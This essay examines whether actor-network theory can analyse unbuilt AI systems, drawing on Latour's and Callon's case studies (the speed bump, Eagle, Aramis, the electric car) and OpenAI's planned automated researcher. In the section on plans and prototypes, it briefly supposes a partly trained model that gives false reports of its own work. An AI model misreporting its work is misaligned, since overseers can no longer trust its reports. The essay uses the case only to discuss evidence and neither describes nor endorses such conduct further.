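# Can actor-network theory say anything about AI systems that do not yet exist?

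## Actor-network theory and the kinds of AI that do not yet exist

Actor-network theory (ANT) is an approach to the social study of science and technology. Researchers use it to explain how a scientific fact, machine or institution came about by tracing the links among the people and things involved. They treat people and things the same way, so a microbe or a measuring instrument can be an actor as much as a government minister can. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed the approach in the 1980s, and other researchers have since used it to study markets, law, hospitals and cities.

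Much of the argument about artificial intelligence concerns systems that nobody has built. Companies announce them, forecasters predict when they will arrive, and philosophers reason about what they would do. It is not obvious that actor-network theory applies to such systems, because the theory relies on evidence of action and these systems have not yet acted.

### Laboratories, scallops and microbes

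The approach grew out of first-hand studies of laboratories and technical disputes that a loose group of researchers began in the late 1970s, according to Lezaun's *Actor-Network Theory* (2017). Latour and the sociologist Steve Woolgar examined how researchers at the Salk Institute in California produced facts, and published the result in 1979 as *Laboratory Life*, subtitled "The Social Construction of Scientific Facts". They dropped the word "social" from the second edition in 1986 because they had concluded that it no longer meant anything if it applied to everything that went on in a laboratory.

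The classic case study, by Callon, dates from the same year. A few marine biologists wanted to introduce scallop harvesting on the coast of Brittany. They had to deal with fishermen and sceptical colleagues, but also with currents, parasites and scallop larvae, which might or might not attach themselves to the nets. Callon used the same vocabulary of negotiation and alliance to describe all these dealings. In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) names this paper, Law's work on Portuguese ships and his own work on Louis Pasteur's microbes as the three texts that started the theory in earnest. For the Pasteur study, Latour went through fifty years of three scientific journals and recorded which entities the writers mentioned and how the writers connected them.

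All three cases concern things that had already happened. The ships had sailed, and the larvae had attached themselves or drifted off.

### A speed bump

In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour illustrates the vocabulary with a campus speed bump, which the French call a "sleeping policeman". To slow drivers down, the university could post an officer or put up a sign. Its engineers instead lay a ridge of concrete across the road, and the cars slow.

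Latour counts a thing as an actor if it makes a difference to what another agent does and a trial can detect that difference. The speed bump qualifies, since anyone could time cars with and without it. It does not need intentions. Latour does not hold that objects determine what people do, and he lists many weaker ways they can take part, including allowing, encouraging, suggesting and blocking. He and Callon often wrote "actant", a term from the semiotician A. J. Greimas, to avoid the human associations of "actor".

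In translation, one actor links itself to another and changes what both do. Callon borrowed the word from the philosopher Michel Serres, who held that every message is somewhat distorted on its way. On the campus, a driver who may once have slowed down to avoid endangering students now slows down for the speed bump to protect his car's suspension. The university gets the behaviour it wanted, but for a different reason. The speed rule also changes when it moves from signs and officers into concrete, a step that Latour calls delegation. An officer can listen to a driver's argument or wave an ambulance through, but the bump jolts every vehicle that crosses it, at any hour.

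The network is the whole chain of people, devices, texts and institutions that produces the slowing. Here it includes lawmakers, a chancellor, engineers, gravel, paint and standard calculations. Latour credits an action to the whole chain rather than to its most visible member, hence his remark that "Boeing 747s do not fly, airlines fly."

In actor-network theory, the analyst's rule is to follow the actors, recording the links they make and adding no hidden causes. By this standard, "social norms slowed the traffic" is a poor explanation unless the analyst can show how the norms reached the driver and what they changed. Latour even excludes from an account anything that has left no trace, where a trace is any direct or indirect evidence that something has acted.

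In 1992 the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected to actor-network theory's treatment of things, arguing that a sociologist has no independent access to what scallops do. As Lezaun reports their argument, the analyst must rely on ordinary scientific research for that part of the story, and so tends to repeat the version of the scientists who won. Callon and Latour replied that they had never set out to give social explanations of things, but wanted to explain society, of which things are a large part. That reply does not address the worry about evidence. The same worry applies to an AI model that its developer has not yet released, since an outsider who wants to know what the model does will depend heavily on the developer's own tests.

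### Method or metaphysics

Latour's writings support two readings of actor-network theory. On the descriptive reading, the theory is a method for studying things and makes no claims about what they are. The main text for this reading is *Reassembling the Social*, especially an imaginary conversation in which a doctoral student asks a professor how to apply the theory to a company. The professor answers that it is a theory "about how to study things", and mostly a negative one. The student can use it to avoid sorting what he finds into ready-made categories such as "technology", "psychology" and "politics", but not to learn in advance what connects his findings. The professor compares the theory to a pencil rather than to the shape someone draws with it. On this reading, even the word "network" refers to a quality of the researcher's text. An account has this quality when every participant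 in it makes a difference, whether the subject is a symphony or a sewer system.

On the metaphysical reading, the same vocabulary describes what exists, namely actors, all on the same footing and each made up of its relations. Latour says in *Reassembling the Social* that he laid the philosophical foundation in *Irreductions*, the second part of his book on Pasteur, and admits that he made it hard to grasp. He is blunter in "A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans," a chapter of *Pandora's Hope*: "essence is existence and existence is action." His main example there is a man with a gun. Campaigners against gun sales hold that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association holds that people do. Latour thinks both sides make the same mistake, since each starts with a finished thing whose nature is settled before the man and the gun meet. In his account, the two change each other. A sporting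 gun becomes a weapon, and someone who wanted only to injure now wants to kill. This position is close to actualism, the view that a thing is only what it is and does now, with no unexercised powers.

Latour never settled on whether actor-network theory is a method or an ontology, meaning an account of what exists. In *On recalling ANT*, based on a 1997 lecture, Latour (1999) calls it "a method and not a theory" and compares it to perspective drawing, whose construction lines vanish once the picture is done. But in the same essay he grants that the sociologist Michael Lynch had a point in proposing to rename it "actant-rhizome ontology". *Pandora's Hope*, which contains the line about essence and action, came out the same year. In his 2005 book defending the method, he also gives the theory's philosophical meaning as a principle of irreduction, which holds that no actor merely passes on the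 force of another, because each one changes what it transmits.

One way to reconcile the two comes from the conversation with the student, where the professor says that actors produce their own metaphysics and ontologies, which the researcher should record. Such a method would record many metaphysics while having none of its own. But Latour asserts the line about essence and action himself, rather than reporting the view of a driver or gun owner, so a reader has to take it as a claim about the world. Later practitioners have not settled the matter. *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory* (Blok, Farías and Roberts, 2020) includes a chapter by Casper Bruun Jensen on whether Lynch's name is the better one after all.

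Using the method commits a researcher to less than accepting the metaphysics does. A researcher can follow the actors through a shipyard while holding any view about what ships ultimately are. Someone who accepts the metaphysics has a good reason to use the method, but also has much more to defend.

### Three ways of not existing yet

The phrase "AI that does not yet exist" covers quite different situations. One is a system in development, such as the model Anthropic is building to succeed its present Claude systems. The finished product does not exist, but code, staff, data and tests do, and someone with access could observe them. Developers can also try out intermediate versions during training. Those versions act, in the plain sense that their outputs lead engineers to change something.

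A planned system has a stated goal, a specification or a date, but nobody has built it. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An observer can study the announcement and any budgets and hiring that follow from it, but the system has no behaviour to study yet.

A hypothetical system is a kind of AI known only from arguments or scenarios. The usual example is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. People have written books and thought experiments about superintelligence and disputed its definition, but there is no specification that an engineer could build it from.

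The speed bump helps to distinguish an AI system from the documents about it. Before the bump is built, it has slowed nobody, but the engineer's drawing of it may already have started a quarrel in the chancellor's office or won a contractor some work. If so, the drawing is an actor by Latour's two questions, and the bump is not one yet. Similarly, a company's roadmap can move money and people years before the system it describes runs.

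A system can move from one of these kinds to another. A planned system becomes a system in development once a team starts work on it. A company can also adopt a hypothetical system as its goal, which gives an analyst a plan to examine but does not by itself bring the system closer to existing.

### Three things to ask of the theory

People who ask whether actor-network theory can deal with future AI may have any of three tasks in mind. OpenAI's date of March 2028 can serve as an example for all three.

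Describing the forecast means recording the measurements and meetings through which OpenAI's staff arrived at the date, and then its effects once it is public. It may attract recruits, reassure investors or lead a rival to bring its own schedule forward. Weighing the forecast means judging whether the measurements behind it are sound and whether they bear on research at all. Making a forecast means stating what will happen, for instance that OpenAI will miss the date, or that the system will arrive and behave in a certain way.

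Describing how a forecast is made and weighing its reliability take different skills. A sociologist could spend a year in a weather service and document every step from the balloon to the evening bulletin without being able to say whether it will rain on Thursday. She might well learn enough to notice that the service relies on a faulty station, and she would then be starting to weigh the forecasts as well as describe them. For AI forecasts, it is an open question how far a description can move toward evaluation before it needs standards from elsewhere.

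The answer therefore depends on which kind of system and which task someone means. Describing a forecast about superintelligence is ordinary fieldwork, because the forecast exists and people made it. Stating how a superintelligence would behave is at the other extreme, because there is no such system to study. Weighing a developer's claim about a half-trained model falls in between, since there is some evidence of what the model does and the dispute is over how much that evidence supports. A critic who finds the theory useless for AI's future and a defender who finds it ideal may be thinking of different cases.

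Researchers can use actor-network theory to study new things. Latour recommends it for subjects that change fast and have blurred boundaries, and thinks other social theories work well enough for settled ones. But the new companies and technologies he has in mind already exist, so researchers can follow them. The student in the dialogue can visit a firm and interview executives, and his problem is that he has collected too much material.

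Whether actor-network theory is read as a method or a metaphysics also affects what follows if it cannot be applied to an unbuilt system. If it is a method, this is a limit of that method alone. An engineer with a scaling curve (a graph of how performance rises with computing power) or an economist with a model of investment might still have something to say about the system, and nothing in the theory would count against them. If it is a metaphysics on which things are nothing beyond what they do, the engineer and the economist have the same problem, because the unbuilt system would have no hidden capacities for their methods to detect. That conclusion is much stronger, and its premises need separate examination.

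## The rule against describing what has left no trace

The descriptive case against discussing unbuilt AI comes from a conversation between a doctoral student and a professor in Latour's *Reassembling the Social*. The student's supervisor wants a framework, but the professor tells him to describe the company he is studying and stop when he reaches the word limit. When the student asks what to do about actors that seem to do nothing, the professor compares them to a country from which no sixteenth-century traveller had returned, which a mapmaker should leave blank.

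Some of this is comedy. In *A Dialog on Actor Network Theory with a (Somewhat) Socratic Professor*, a separately published version of the dialogue, Latour says that he uses polemics and irony and goes over well-known weaknesses of the method. But he states the same rule in his own voice earlier in the book, where he writes that an agency that makes no difference and leaves no trace is not an agency.

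### Description without added causes

The student assumes that he must first describe the company and then explain it. The professor thinks the second step is a mistake and says that "if your description needs an explanation, it's not a good description". He argues that sociologists who explain something usually add another actor to give the others the energy to act. If the added actor changed something, it belonged in the description all along, and the network was longer than the student thought. Otherwise, the student should throw it out.

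The student's colleagues explain things by "market pressure" or "IBM corporate culture". The professor lets them keep such phrases as shorthand, but he points out that a cause that affects every actor equally cannot explain the differences among them. Suppose someone writes that competition leads AI developers to cut safety testing short. A researcher following the professor would look for the customer who threatened to leave, the manager who moved the release date and the tests that the team then dropped, and once she had found these she would not need "competition" to explain what happened.

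This also makes the method poor at prediction, even where traces are plentiful. The student wants to move from his case to a cause, and from the cause to its effects, as a physicist can with a pendulum using Galileo's law. The professor doubts that anyone will find such a law for a company. Elsewhere in the book, Latour explains why by distinguishing intermediaries, which pass on what they receive unchanged, from mediators, which alter it. With intermediaries, someone who knows the input can predict the output fairly well. With mediators, causes supply only "occasions, circumstances, and precedents" for what follows. Someone who predicts next year's accidents from the claim that "competition shortens testing" treats every manager, engineer and regulator in between as an intermediary. Latour would want to see what each of them did, which is impossible before they act.

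### The argument for silence

A reader who takes the blank map literally can argue as follows:

1. An account may contain only what has left traces.
2. A system that does not exist has left none.
3. So no account may contain it.

How much the opening premise excludes depends on why Latour made the rule. His target is a style of sociology that explains people's behaviour by forces they cannot see and would deny. He complains that its practitioners take their informants' objections as proof that the explanation is right, so they can never be proved wrong, and he compares this to conspiracy theory. The rule is meant to remedy bad explanations of things that have already happened. A forecaster usually claims that a system will exist, not that it is already at work behind the scenes.

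The rule is also less strict than the blank map suggests. The student asks about actors whom others have repressed or silenced, and the professor replies that the proof of their presence "might be indirect, far-fetched, complicated, but you need it." If an unseen thing moves other things and the researcher can document those moves, the professor counts it as visible. In Latour's example from *Hamlet*, Polonius is hiding behind a curtain, and even Hamlet has to hear a noise before he can know that anyone is there. Hamlet then kills Polonius, believing he is stabbing the king, so a trace can show that somebody is present without showing who it is. Latour does not object to the invisible entities of the natural sciences either. He says scientists introduce them to account for the most awkward details of their data, whereas sociologists introduce theirs to look away from such details.

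An outsider might infer the existence of a secret AI model from indirect proof of this kind, such as a company's electricity use, its job advertisements and a new reluctance among its staff to discuss their work. The student's worry about silenced actors is serious here, because a developer can keep its test results private, and "no trace" may then mean only that outsiders cannot reach the traces.

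But all these inferences go from an effect back to its cause, as from the noise to Polonius. A system that nobody has built has had no effects, so evidence about the future has to be of another kind. A keel in a shipyard is a good reason to expect a ship, although the keel is not an effect of the ship. The professor never discusses this kind of evidence. He asks for proof that something is present, but someone who predicts an AI system for 2028 has not claimed that it is already present.

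Latour wants researchers to record what people say made them act, whether that is God, capitalism or their own will, without deciding in advance which of these influences are real. In his dialogue between a professor and a student, the professor says the student could use actor-network theory to describe a fictional character. So if an engineer says she changed jobs because superintelligence is coming, both the move and her reason belong in the account, even though superintelligence does not yet exist.

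Latour objects to sociologists who write "social structure" when a believer says that God called her. A researcher who writes "her belief about superintelligence" where an engineer said "superintelligence" is probably not making the same mistake, because the engineer herself places superintelligence in the future. The believer reports a call that has already come, while the engineer reports acting on an expectation, so the researcher is following the engineer's account rather than correcting it.

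The argument shows only that an account may not credit an unbuilt system with having done anything, which is much weaker than the original conclusion. A researcher can still write about the system as something that people plan, expect or fear, but the rule gives her no way to tell whether they are right.

### What plans, prototypes and earlier models are traces of

At least some of what people mean by future AI has already left traces, even though the systems do not yet exist. Latour lists the occasions on which researchers can most easily see what objects do, starting with the workshop, the design department and the laboratory. In such places, he writes, objects lead a complex life through "meetings, plans, sketches, regulations, and trials". Once they are finished and installed, people stop noticing them until something breaks. He also recommends construction sites, because a visitor there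 can watch a thing come into existence and feel that it might still fail.

A system in development is therefore a good subject for the method, but it is hard to say which system the traces belong to. Suppose a team tests a model midway through training and finds that it gives false reports of its own work. The test result is a trace of that version. The team then changes the training so that later versions will behave differently, and the better it does this, the less anyone can learn from the result about the finished product. The professor's slogan is that there is no information, only transformation. A researcher who follows him cannot assume that a trait will survive further training intact, so someone has to test for it again.

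This difficulty is easy to miss in hindsight. A historian can call an early sketch a trace of the finished machine because she knows which machine came of it. The people who made the sketch couldn't yet know whether it would lead to that machine, a different one, or none, as in the abandoned projects that some researchers study.

Earlier models raise a similar problem, which has a close parallel in the Brittany scallop study. Callon (1986) recounts in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* that three biologists had seen larvae in Japan anchor themselves to collectors, where they grew safe from predators. The biologists wanted to know whether the technique would work in the bay of Saint-Brieuc, where the scallops belonged to a different species, *Pecten maximus*. Scientists had paid little attention to its development, and the fishermen had only seen adults. The Japanese larvae had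 left plenty of traces, but these could not settle whether the French larvae would anchor at all.

The voyage was still useful, because it gave the researchers a reason to try the technique and a precise question to test on the larvae. An existing AI model can do the same for people thinking about its successor. How far its behaviour carries over depends on what the developer changes, and a researcher who has followed the engineers will know more about that than one who has read only the announcement. But like the biologists, she will still be making an inference from one case to another, and the method has no rule for judging how strong that inference is.

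A planned system has left no trace. Its specification describes it but is not a trace of it, just as an artist's impression of an unknown animal is not a footprint. OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher is a trace of the people who set that goal, and any hiring or spending that follows is evidence only that the company intends to build one.

Plans also tend to include assumptions about what the planned thing will be like. In their proposals, the Saint-Brieuc researchers already assumed that the scallops could anchor themselves and would "accept" a shelter. Callon reports this as the researchers' definition without endorsing it, because his rule is that an observer should not fix an actor's identity while the participants are still negotiating it. An analyst should take the same care with the phrase "automated AI researcher". A company may count a system as one if it completes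 well-specified experiments, while a critic may insist that it choose its own problems. An analyst who picks one of these definitions takes a side before there is any system to apply it to.

A researcher studying a hypothetical AI system will find only traces left by books, arguments and the people influenced by them. Latour says that researchers can turn to fiction when everything else has failed, including counterfactual history, thought experiments and what he calls "scientifiction", but he recommends it for solid objects that exist today and whose ties to people have become hard to see. A researcher who imagines a city without its bridge can still go and look at the bridge, whereas she has nothing comparable to look at when she imagines a superintelligence. Latour also insists that social scientists are accountable for the accuracy of their texts, which are never "just" stories, so a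 researcher who uses fiction still needs proof.

### Why silence forbids dismissal

The rule bars researchers from describing something that has left no trace, but it doesn't allow them to conclude that the thing doesn't or won't exist. A sceptic therefore can't use the rule to dismiss the whole subject of superintelligence as fantasy because nobody has found a trace of one.

Latour takes the same attitude to the unknown near the end of his book. He uses "plasma" for everything that nobody has yet measured or connected to anything else, and calls it "not hidden, simply unknown". He suggests that if the social world researchers have mapped were the London Underground, the plasma would be the rest of London. He tells sociologists not to fill in the blanks. He also thinks this ignorance helps explain why events surprise people, as when the Soviet empire vanished in a few months or a worldwide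 company suddenly goes bankrupt. Because he allows for such surprises, his rule against describing what has left no trace seems a poor basis for arguing that none are coming.

Latour goes further than recommending silence, since he says outright that an agency without traces is not an agency. But this denial applies only to the present. It allows a researcher to write that no superintelligence is acting in today's disputes about AI. A sceptic who says that none ever will, or that the systems of 2028 will be harmless, is making a forecast, which needs as much support as the forecast it contradicts. The sceptic may well have that support, for instance in the cost of chips or a shortage of training data. The case would then rest on economics and engineering, which other people can check, and the absence of traces would add nothing to it.

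Callon's principle of agnosticism has a similar implication. It requires the observer of a controversy to stay impartial between the scientific and technical arguments and not to censor what the participants say about society. He thought that earlier sociologists had followed only half of this principle. They treated scientists' claims about solar neutrinos as open to dispute but their own claims about social classes and interests as settled, although sociologists argued about these too. An analyst of the AI debate would make the same mistake if she attributed warnings about superintelligence to the commercial interests of the people who issue them but took the sceptics' arguments at face value, or if she did the reverse.

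Impartial description is of limited use to a government that must decide whether to regulate a system before it exists. The government needs some estimate of how likely the system is, and an analyst who declines to say whether OpenAI will meet its date has not given one. Latour wants researchers to lay out a controversy, follow how the participants settle it, and only then take up the political question of what kind of common world should result. This order makes sense if the dispute can wait. But if a government faces a deadline, abstaining is also a decision, and it may favour those content with the status quo.

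### New topics and a slow method

The professor says a student needs actor-network theory for new topics, when things are changing fast. At first, this advice seems hard to reconcile with the rule against describing what has left no trace, because that rule would rule out using the theory to describe anything that has not yet happened.

To explain what he means by new, Latour compares ordinary sociology to a fixed frame of reference in physics, which works well enough for slow movement but garbles the data once things accelerate. A researcher using his method does not have to decide beforehand whether a new AI model is a tool, a colleague or a product. She can watch programmers, lawyers and customers work that out, and record where they disagree.

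But when Latour writes that ordinary sociology struggles with what is "not yet" part of the social realm, he means elements that already exist but that nobody has connected yet. The plasma is "not yet measured" in the same sense. There is nothing to measure in an AI system that nobody has built. The two pieces of advice are therefore compatible, but only because the first covers less than it seems to. A researcher who joined a development team on its first day could know more about the new system than any textbook could tell her, but she would know no more about the future than the engineers do.

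The speed of AI development is a bigger problem for the method than the novelty of the systems. Latour jokes that his approach should be called "slowciology" and admits that he can't hurry it, because the researcher has to register every mediator she meets. He warns that events will carry on after she has left. Developers replace their models quickly, so she may well finish her description after the system she studied has gone out of use. She would then face the question that the three biologists brought back from Japan, which is how far the findings from one case apply to the next.

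## Technologies studied before or without completion

Latour's first rule of method in *Science in Action* (1987) is to study "science in action and not ready made science or technology". Researchers can do this by arriving before the facts and machines are complete, or by following later disputes that reopen them. His rule covers the planning stage, so a researcher may start with a nuclear plant that exists only on paper.

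This means actor-network theory can address much of what the argument for silence seemed to rule out. Latour also studied an automated transit system in Paris, and Callon a French electric car, neither of which came into use as its promoters had planned. These studies show how the method deals with something that does not exist. They also let us ask whether a researcher who followed either project could have predicted how it would end.

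### A computer that did not work yet

Latour takes the term "black box" from cybernetics, where people use it for machinery so complex that they consider only its inputs and outputs. In his example, a computer scientist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris switches on an Eclipse MV/8000 in October 1985 to look at a picture of DNA, taking the computer for granted. A few years earlier, it had been a prototype called Eagle that engineers in Massachusetts could not keep running. Their debugging program was a year late, and their manager, Tom West, had chosen a new chip whose manufacturer was going bankrupt.

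Latour argues that Eagle did not work while West was keeping the software, marketing and manufacturing departments interested in it, so its working cannot explain their interest. People who use a finished machine often say that it succeeded because it worked, and a researcher who first encounters Eagle in 1985 is likely to mistake the result of all that effort for its cause. *An Adept and Amusing Analysis of Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's review of the book, describes Latour's approach as considering "machines before they are machines".

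Latour is less helpful on what anyone could have predicted at the time. One of West's colleagues, Alsing, wanted to write a program that would simulate a perfected Eagle, so that the team could test its code without a prototype. West bet that they would finish debugging the real machine first. Latour says that efficiency could not settle this argument, because only the outcome would show which method was efficient. That is true of the final verdict, but some evidence was available beforehand. Alsing needed the program in six weeks, and by Latour's account it should have taken a year and a half. An outsider would have had a decent reason to side with West, although such reasons sometimes mislead.

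Latour calls his moves from 1985 back to 1980 "flashbacks", and he takes the Eagle story from a book that the journalist Tracy Kidder published in 1981, so he knew that the computer had gone on sale. Under his rule, the researcher writes about the engineers without using anything they could not have known, which a historian can do decades later. A researcher studying an AI system planned for 2028 cannot yet look back from that year. She has to do her research before the system is finished, without knowing which of her notes will turn out to matter.

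### Aramis

Aramis was a plan for small driverless cars that would take a few passengers at a time to the station of their choice. The cars would run on a track in convoys, kept together by electronic and optical signals rather than mechanical couplings. French engineers worked on the project from 1969 until the government ended it in 1987. Latour's book about it, *Aramis, or, The Love of Technology*, came out in French in 1993 and in English in 1996.

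The book takes the form of a murder investigation, in which a fictional sociology professor called Norbert and a fictional engineering student use real evidence to try to find out who killed Aramis. In *X-morphising*, a long review of the book, the geographers Laurier and Philo (1999) write that Latour's sources include planning papers, consultants' reports, memos, scribbled notes, maps, photographs and in-depth interviews with many of the people involved. Latour uses different typefaces to distinguish real documents from invented conversations.

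Latour treats the unbuilt machine as something that can be more or less real. *Learning from the Little Engines That Couldn't*, by the science-fiction scholars Bould and Vint (2006), quotes passages in which he calls a technological project a fiction at the outset, because the thing does not exist. He describes engineers at this stage as novelists who invent a vehicle, its passengers and the occasions on which they will use it. A project then "takes on reality, or loses it, by degrees" as people and things join it or leave. A minister who commits money makes it more real, and so does a motor that runs on the test track. If the minister changes his mind, the project loses some of that reality.

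The chapter titles roughly outline what happened to Aramis. "An Exciting Innovation" leads to "Is Aramis Feasible?" and then to "Shilly-Shallying in the Seventies". A chapter on 1984 is titled "Aramis Exists for Real", and the last one before the epilogue is "Aramis Is Ready to Go (Away)". By Laurier and Philo's count, the project went through four phases of increasing scale and cost, with real engineering successes along the way. So it never moved steadily from idea to object. After 1987 it again existed mostly on paper, although other machines used its motors and its engineers took what they had learned to other projects.

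It is also hard to say what the project was meant to build. The participants called the first Aramis, the one that could do everything, "nominal", and later versions "simplified" or "very simplified". Latour notes in a footnote that "nominal" can also mean existing in name only. MIT Technology Review reported in *A Journey More Important than its Destination* that Norbert, midway through the investigation, finds at least fifteen competing definitions of the system. In an article on the case, which appeared in Spanish as *Etnografía de un caso de «alta tecnología»* (1993), Latour counts twenty and says the groups involved were trying to build all of them at the same time.

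That article shows how much a researcher can describe without a working machine. In March 1988, after the project had ended, one of Latour's informants unfolded the master plan for him and remarked that there were a lot of people in there. Most of them were not human. The plan divided decisions among the cars, the track, a control unit for each section and a central command post. The cars and the section control units were to make most decisions between them, and quickly, but the command post could overrule them and stop the whole system. Only the command post had human operators, and even they were still "humans on paper", in Latour's phrase. This accurately describes what the engineers assigned to each part, but it does not show that the cars would have done what was assigned to them.

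Latour goes further and writes lines for Aramis itself, set in italics, in which the machine comments on its own career, complains of its treatment and finally accuses its makers. Critics call it a mistake to describe a machine in human terms, but Laurier and Philo explain that Latour thinks purely mechanical terms are also a choice of one vocabulary among several. The engineers had already used human terms in their own documents, where they repeatedly wrote of components that "supervise", "notify" and "vote". Laurier and Philo are not fully convinced. They ask whether Latour would have done better to include the messages that the engineers actually recorded from the equipment, such as software print-outs, motor performance figures and safety tests.

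Their question matters more for an unbuilt machine than for a finished one, because a reader who doubts an invented speech by a working train can ride the train. Aramis's best speech avoids this problem because it makes no claim about how the cars would have run. In it, Latour has Aramis ask what a self is, answer that it is "the intersection of all the sets of acts carried out in its name", and wonder whether that intersection is full or empty. Latour could document the acts people carried out in Aramis's name, but he could not have checked a speech about a smooth ride to work in 1995.

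The investigators find no single culprit. Latour blames a shared belief that Aramis was a complete object, which the engineers only had to build and everyone else only had to accept or reject. Because people treated it as finished, they made too few compromises, and it could not change to suit the politicians, passengers and budgets it depended on. The epilogue is titled "Aramis Unloved", and Latour uses "love" to mean persistent care and attention from people who will not take no for an answer. In his article, he explains the failure less romantically. The groups could not agree on what the system should do because the technical problems were so hard that nobody stayed interested long enough to solve them.

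Latour supports this with a comparison to VAL, a relatively successful automated metro in Lille built by the same company and the same engineers. The comparison is useful because it rules out the explanation that these engineers were incompetent or that automated trains could not work in France. Latour calls it a naturally occurring blind test of his interpretation, but it was not blind in the usual sense, because he knew which of the two systems carried passengers when he set out to explain the difference.

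### The electric car and its future society

Callon's *Society in the Making* (1987) examines a project for an electric vehicle, known by its French initials as the VEL, which a group of engineers at Electricité de France, the state electricity company, promoted in the early 1970s. The engineers specified the vehicle and described the society that would drive it. They expected French city-dwellers to turn against consumerism, noise and exhaust fumes, and to stop treating the private car as a sign of status. An electric car would be slower than a petrol car, but such people would not mind because they would want a car only to get about.

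Under the plan, one company would develop the motor and batteries, and Renault would assemble the chassis and make the bodies. Ministries would write favourable regulations and subsidise towns that bought the vehicles. The plan also gave electrochemistry a role, since the engineers hoped that fuel cells with cheap catalysts would eventually open up a mass market. Callon calls these engineers "engineer-sociologists". He thinks their view of society was as much a part of the design as the battery, and that the plan depended on both from the beginning.

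For a few years this future looked plausible. Then the cheap catalysts turned out to become contaminated quickly, which made the fuel cells useless and ruled out a mass market. Renault's engineers, who did not want to end up making bodies for somebody else's car, challenged the rest of the plan. They argued that people who complained about traffic and fumes still wanted their own cars, and that the petrol car could still be improved. They too were doing sociology, and Callon compares the two groups' dispute to one between the leading French sociologists Alain Touraine and Pierre Bourdieu.

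Callon describes the society the engineers forecast in as much detail as the car, without having to believe in either. Whether or not France was moving beyond industrial society, the engineers claimed it was, and that claim affected which companies they approached and which customers they had in mind. This is a strength of the method because the engineers' plan depended on both social change and technical parts such as the catalyst, and a study of only the battery or only public opinion would have missed one of them.

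*Science in Action* has a smaller example from the same field, which Latour took from an earlier paper by Callon. One group in a company says the only way to produce efficient fuel cells quickly is to study the behaviour of electrodes, and it plans a year of research accordingly. A critic replies that only a metallurgist would think so, and that the company should hire people who know solid-state physics. Latour says that, depending on who is believed, the company may or may not go broke and the consumer of the year 2000 may or may not drive a fuel-cell car. He wrote this thirteen years before that date and did not say which outcome he expected.

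### Whether anyone could have predicted the failures

Latour's book and Callon's chapter both describe projects whose fate was already known. Callon had published *The State and Technical Innovation*, about the electric car, in 1980, so he was closer to the events than the chapter's 1987 date suggests. Even so, the chapter looks back on what had been "intended to be" a major innovation. Readers of either account will probably feel that the project was doomed, as they would with most accounts of failure.

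Latour warns against this feeling. Norbert suspects that Aramis acquired a fatal flaw during the final testing stage, when people asked more of the technology than it could deliver. The engineering student suspects that the flaw was already in the first design. Both investigators had full access to the archive and still disagreed about when the failure became inevitable, so an observer at the time would have had little chance of spotting the moment.

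He also rejects the explanations that forecasters use most often. People said Aramis was unprofitable, politically unacceptable or too early for society. Latour objects to these phrases as he does to "market pressure", and he would replace them with the particular people who did or did not tie their own ambitions to the project. But he adds that even a full list of these people would not allow anyone to decide whether they will affect Aramis, "still less to calculate in advance what the impact will be", so his account of the failure does not provide a method for predicting it.

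The most obvious indicator of Aramis's prospects, how real the project had become, would have been misleading. In 1984 Aramis had a government decision behind it, and Latour's chapter title describes it as existing "for Real", but three years later the project had ended.

Another candidate is the book's own "lesson of Aramis", quoted by Downes (2022) in *Aramis, or the Love of Technology*, which is not to innovate in every respect at once. An observer could have applied this early, because Aramis needed new couplings, new motors, new onboard computers and a new track layout at its stations, and each of them could fail. The advice is sensible and gave a fair reason for doubt, but Eagle went on sale despite many problems of its own, including an untried chip, a supplier in trouble and a team still worn out by the failure of its previous computer. Two failures that scholars picked because they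 had failed cannot show how well such signs predict failure. Someone would have to record the signs in a large number of unfinished projects and then wait to see which ones failed.

The number of competing definitions is perhaps more promising, because a researcher could have counted them while the project was running. Following Latour's explanation, she could also check more specifically whether the participants change the design when a new group joins. West did this constantly with Eagle, while Latour says the people behind Aramis did it too little. If this difference held up across many projects, it would help an outsider judge a project's chances, but these cases can't show whether it does.

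Some people at Renault gave reasons to expect the VEL, the electric car, to fail. In keeping with his principle of agnosticism, Callon reports their reasons and the state electricity company's forecast with equal care. His notes would have given a reader at that point two well-described futures and what each depended on, but no ranking. If the plan needed a cheap, durable catalyst, for example, she could check its progress by asking about the catalyst. That is not a forecast, but it is more useful than a general opinion about whether the public is ready for electric cars. Callon later argued that some networks become predictable once everyone's role has settled, but neither of these projects got that far.

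Renault's engineers were also right only for a time. Electric cars are now common, and Renault sells them, though most use lithium-ion batteries rather than fuel cells. It would have been a mistake to conclude in 1987, from one failed plan, that the French would never want an electric car. Similarly, an AI project that misses its date does not show that later ones will fail.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

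OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which gives actor-network researchers a chance to study the technology before it is complete. They have more to study now than when Altman announced the date. In September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI kept March 2028 as its target for the full researcher.

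The announcement makes it harder to say what kind of unbuilt system this is. The automated researcher is still only planned, but the intern exists, and it may turn out to be an early version of the researcher or a separate product that OpenAI later abandons. OpenAI can also give the intern some of the work of building whatever comes next, whereas no Aramis car ever helped to design Aramis. Someone studying the project should therefore count the intern among the participants, along with the engineers who decide which tasks to give it and how far to trust the results.

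She could begin with the definitions, as Norbert did, by asking what a system would have to do before OpenAI's managers called it an automated researcher, and whether the company's safety staff, its investors and outside scientists would agree. If she recorded the answers with their dates, she could tell in 2028 whether the company had met its goal or changed it. Latour's account of Aramis suggests that she should not treat every change as cheating. If compromise helps projects survive, a looser definition may be a sign that this one is doing well, even though OpenAI will have delivered less than it first promised.

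The internal measurements OpenAI used to decide that it had reached the intern milestone need the same attention. Help Net Security, a news site on computer security, reported in September 2026 that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A researcher with access would want to know who picks the tasks, who decides whether a task succeeded and what counts as an intervention, which could range from correcting a file name to rescuing a whole experiment.

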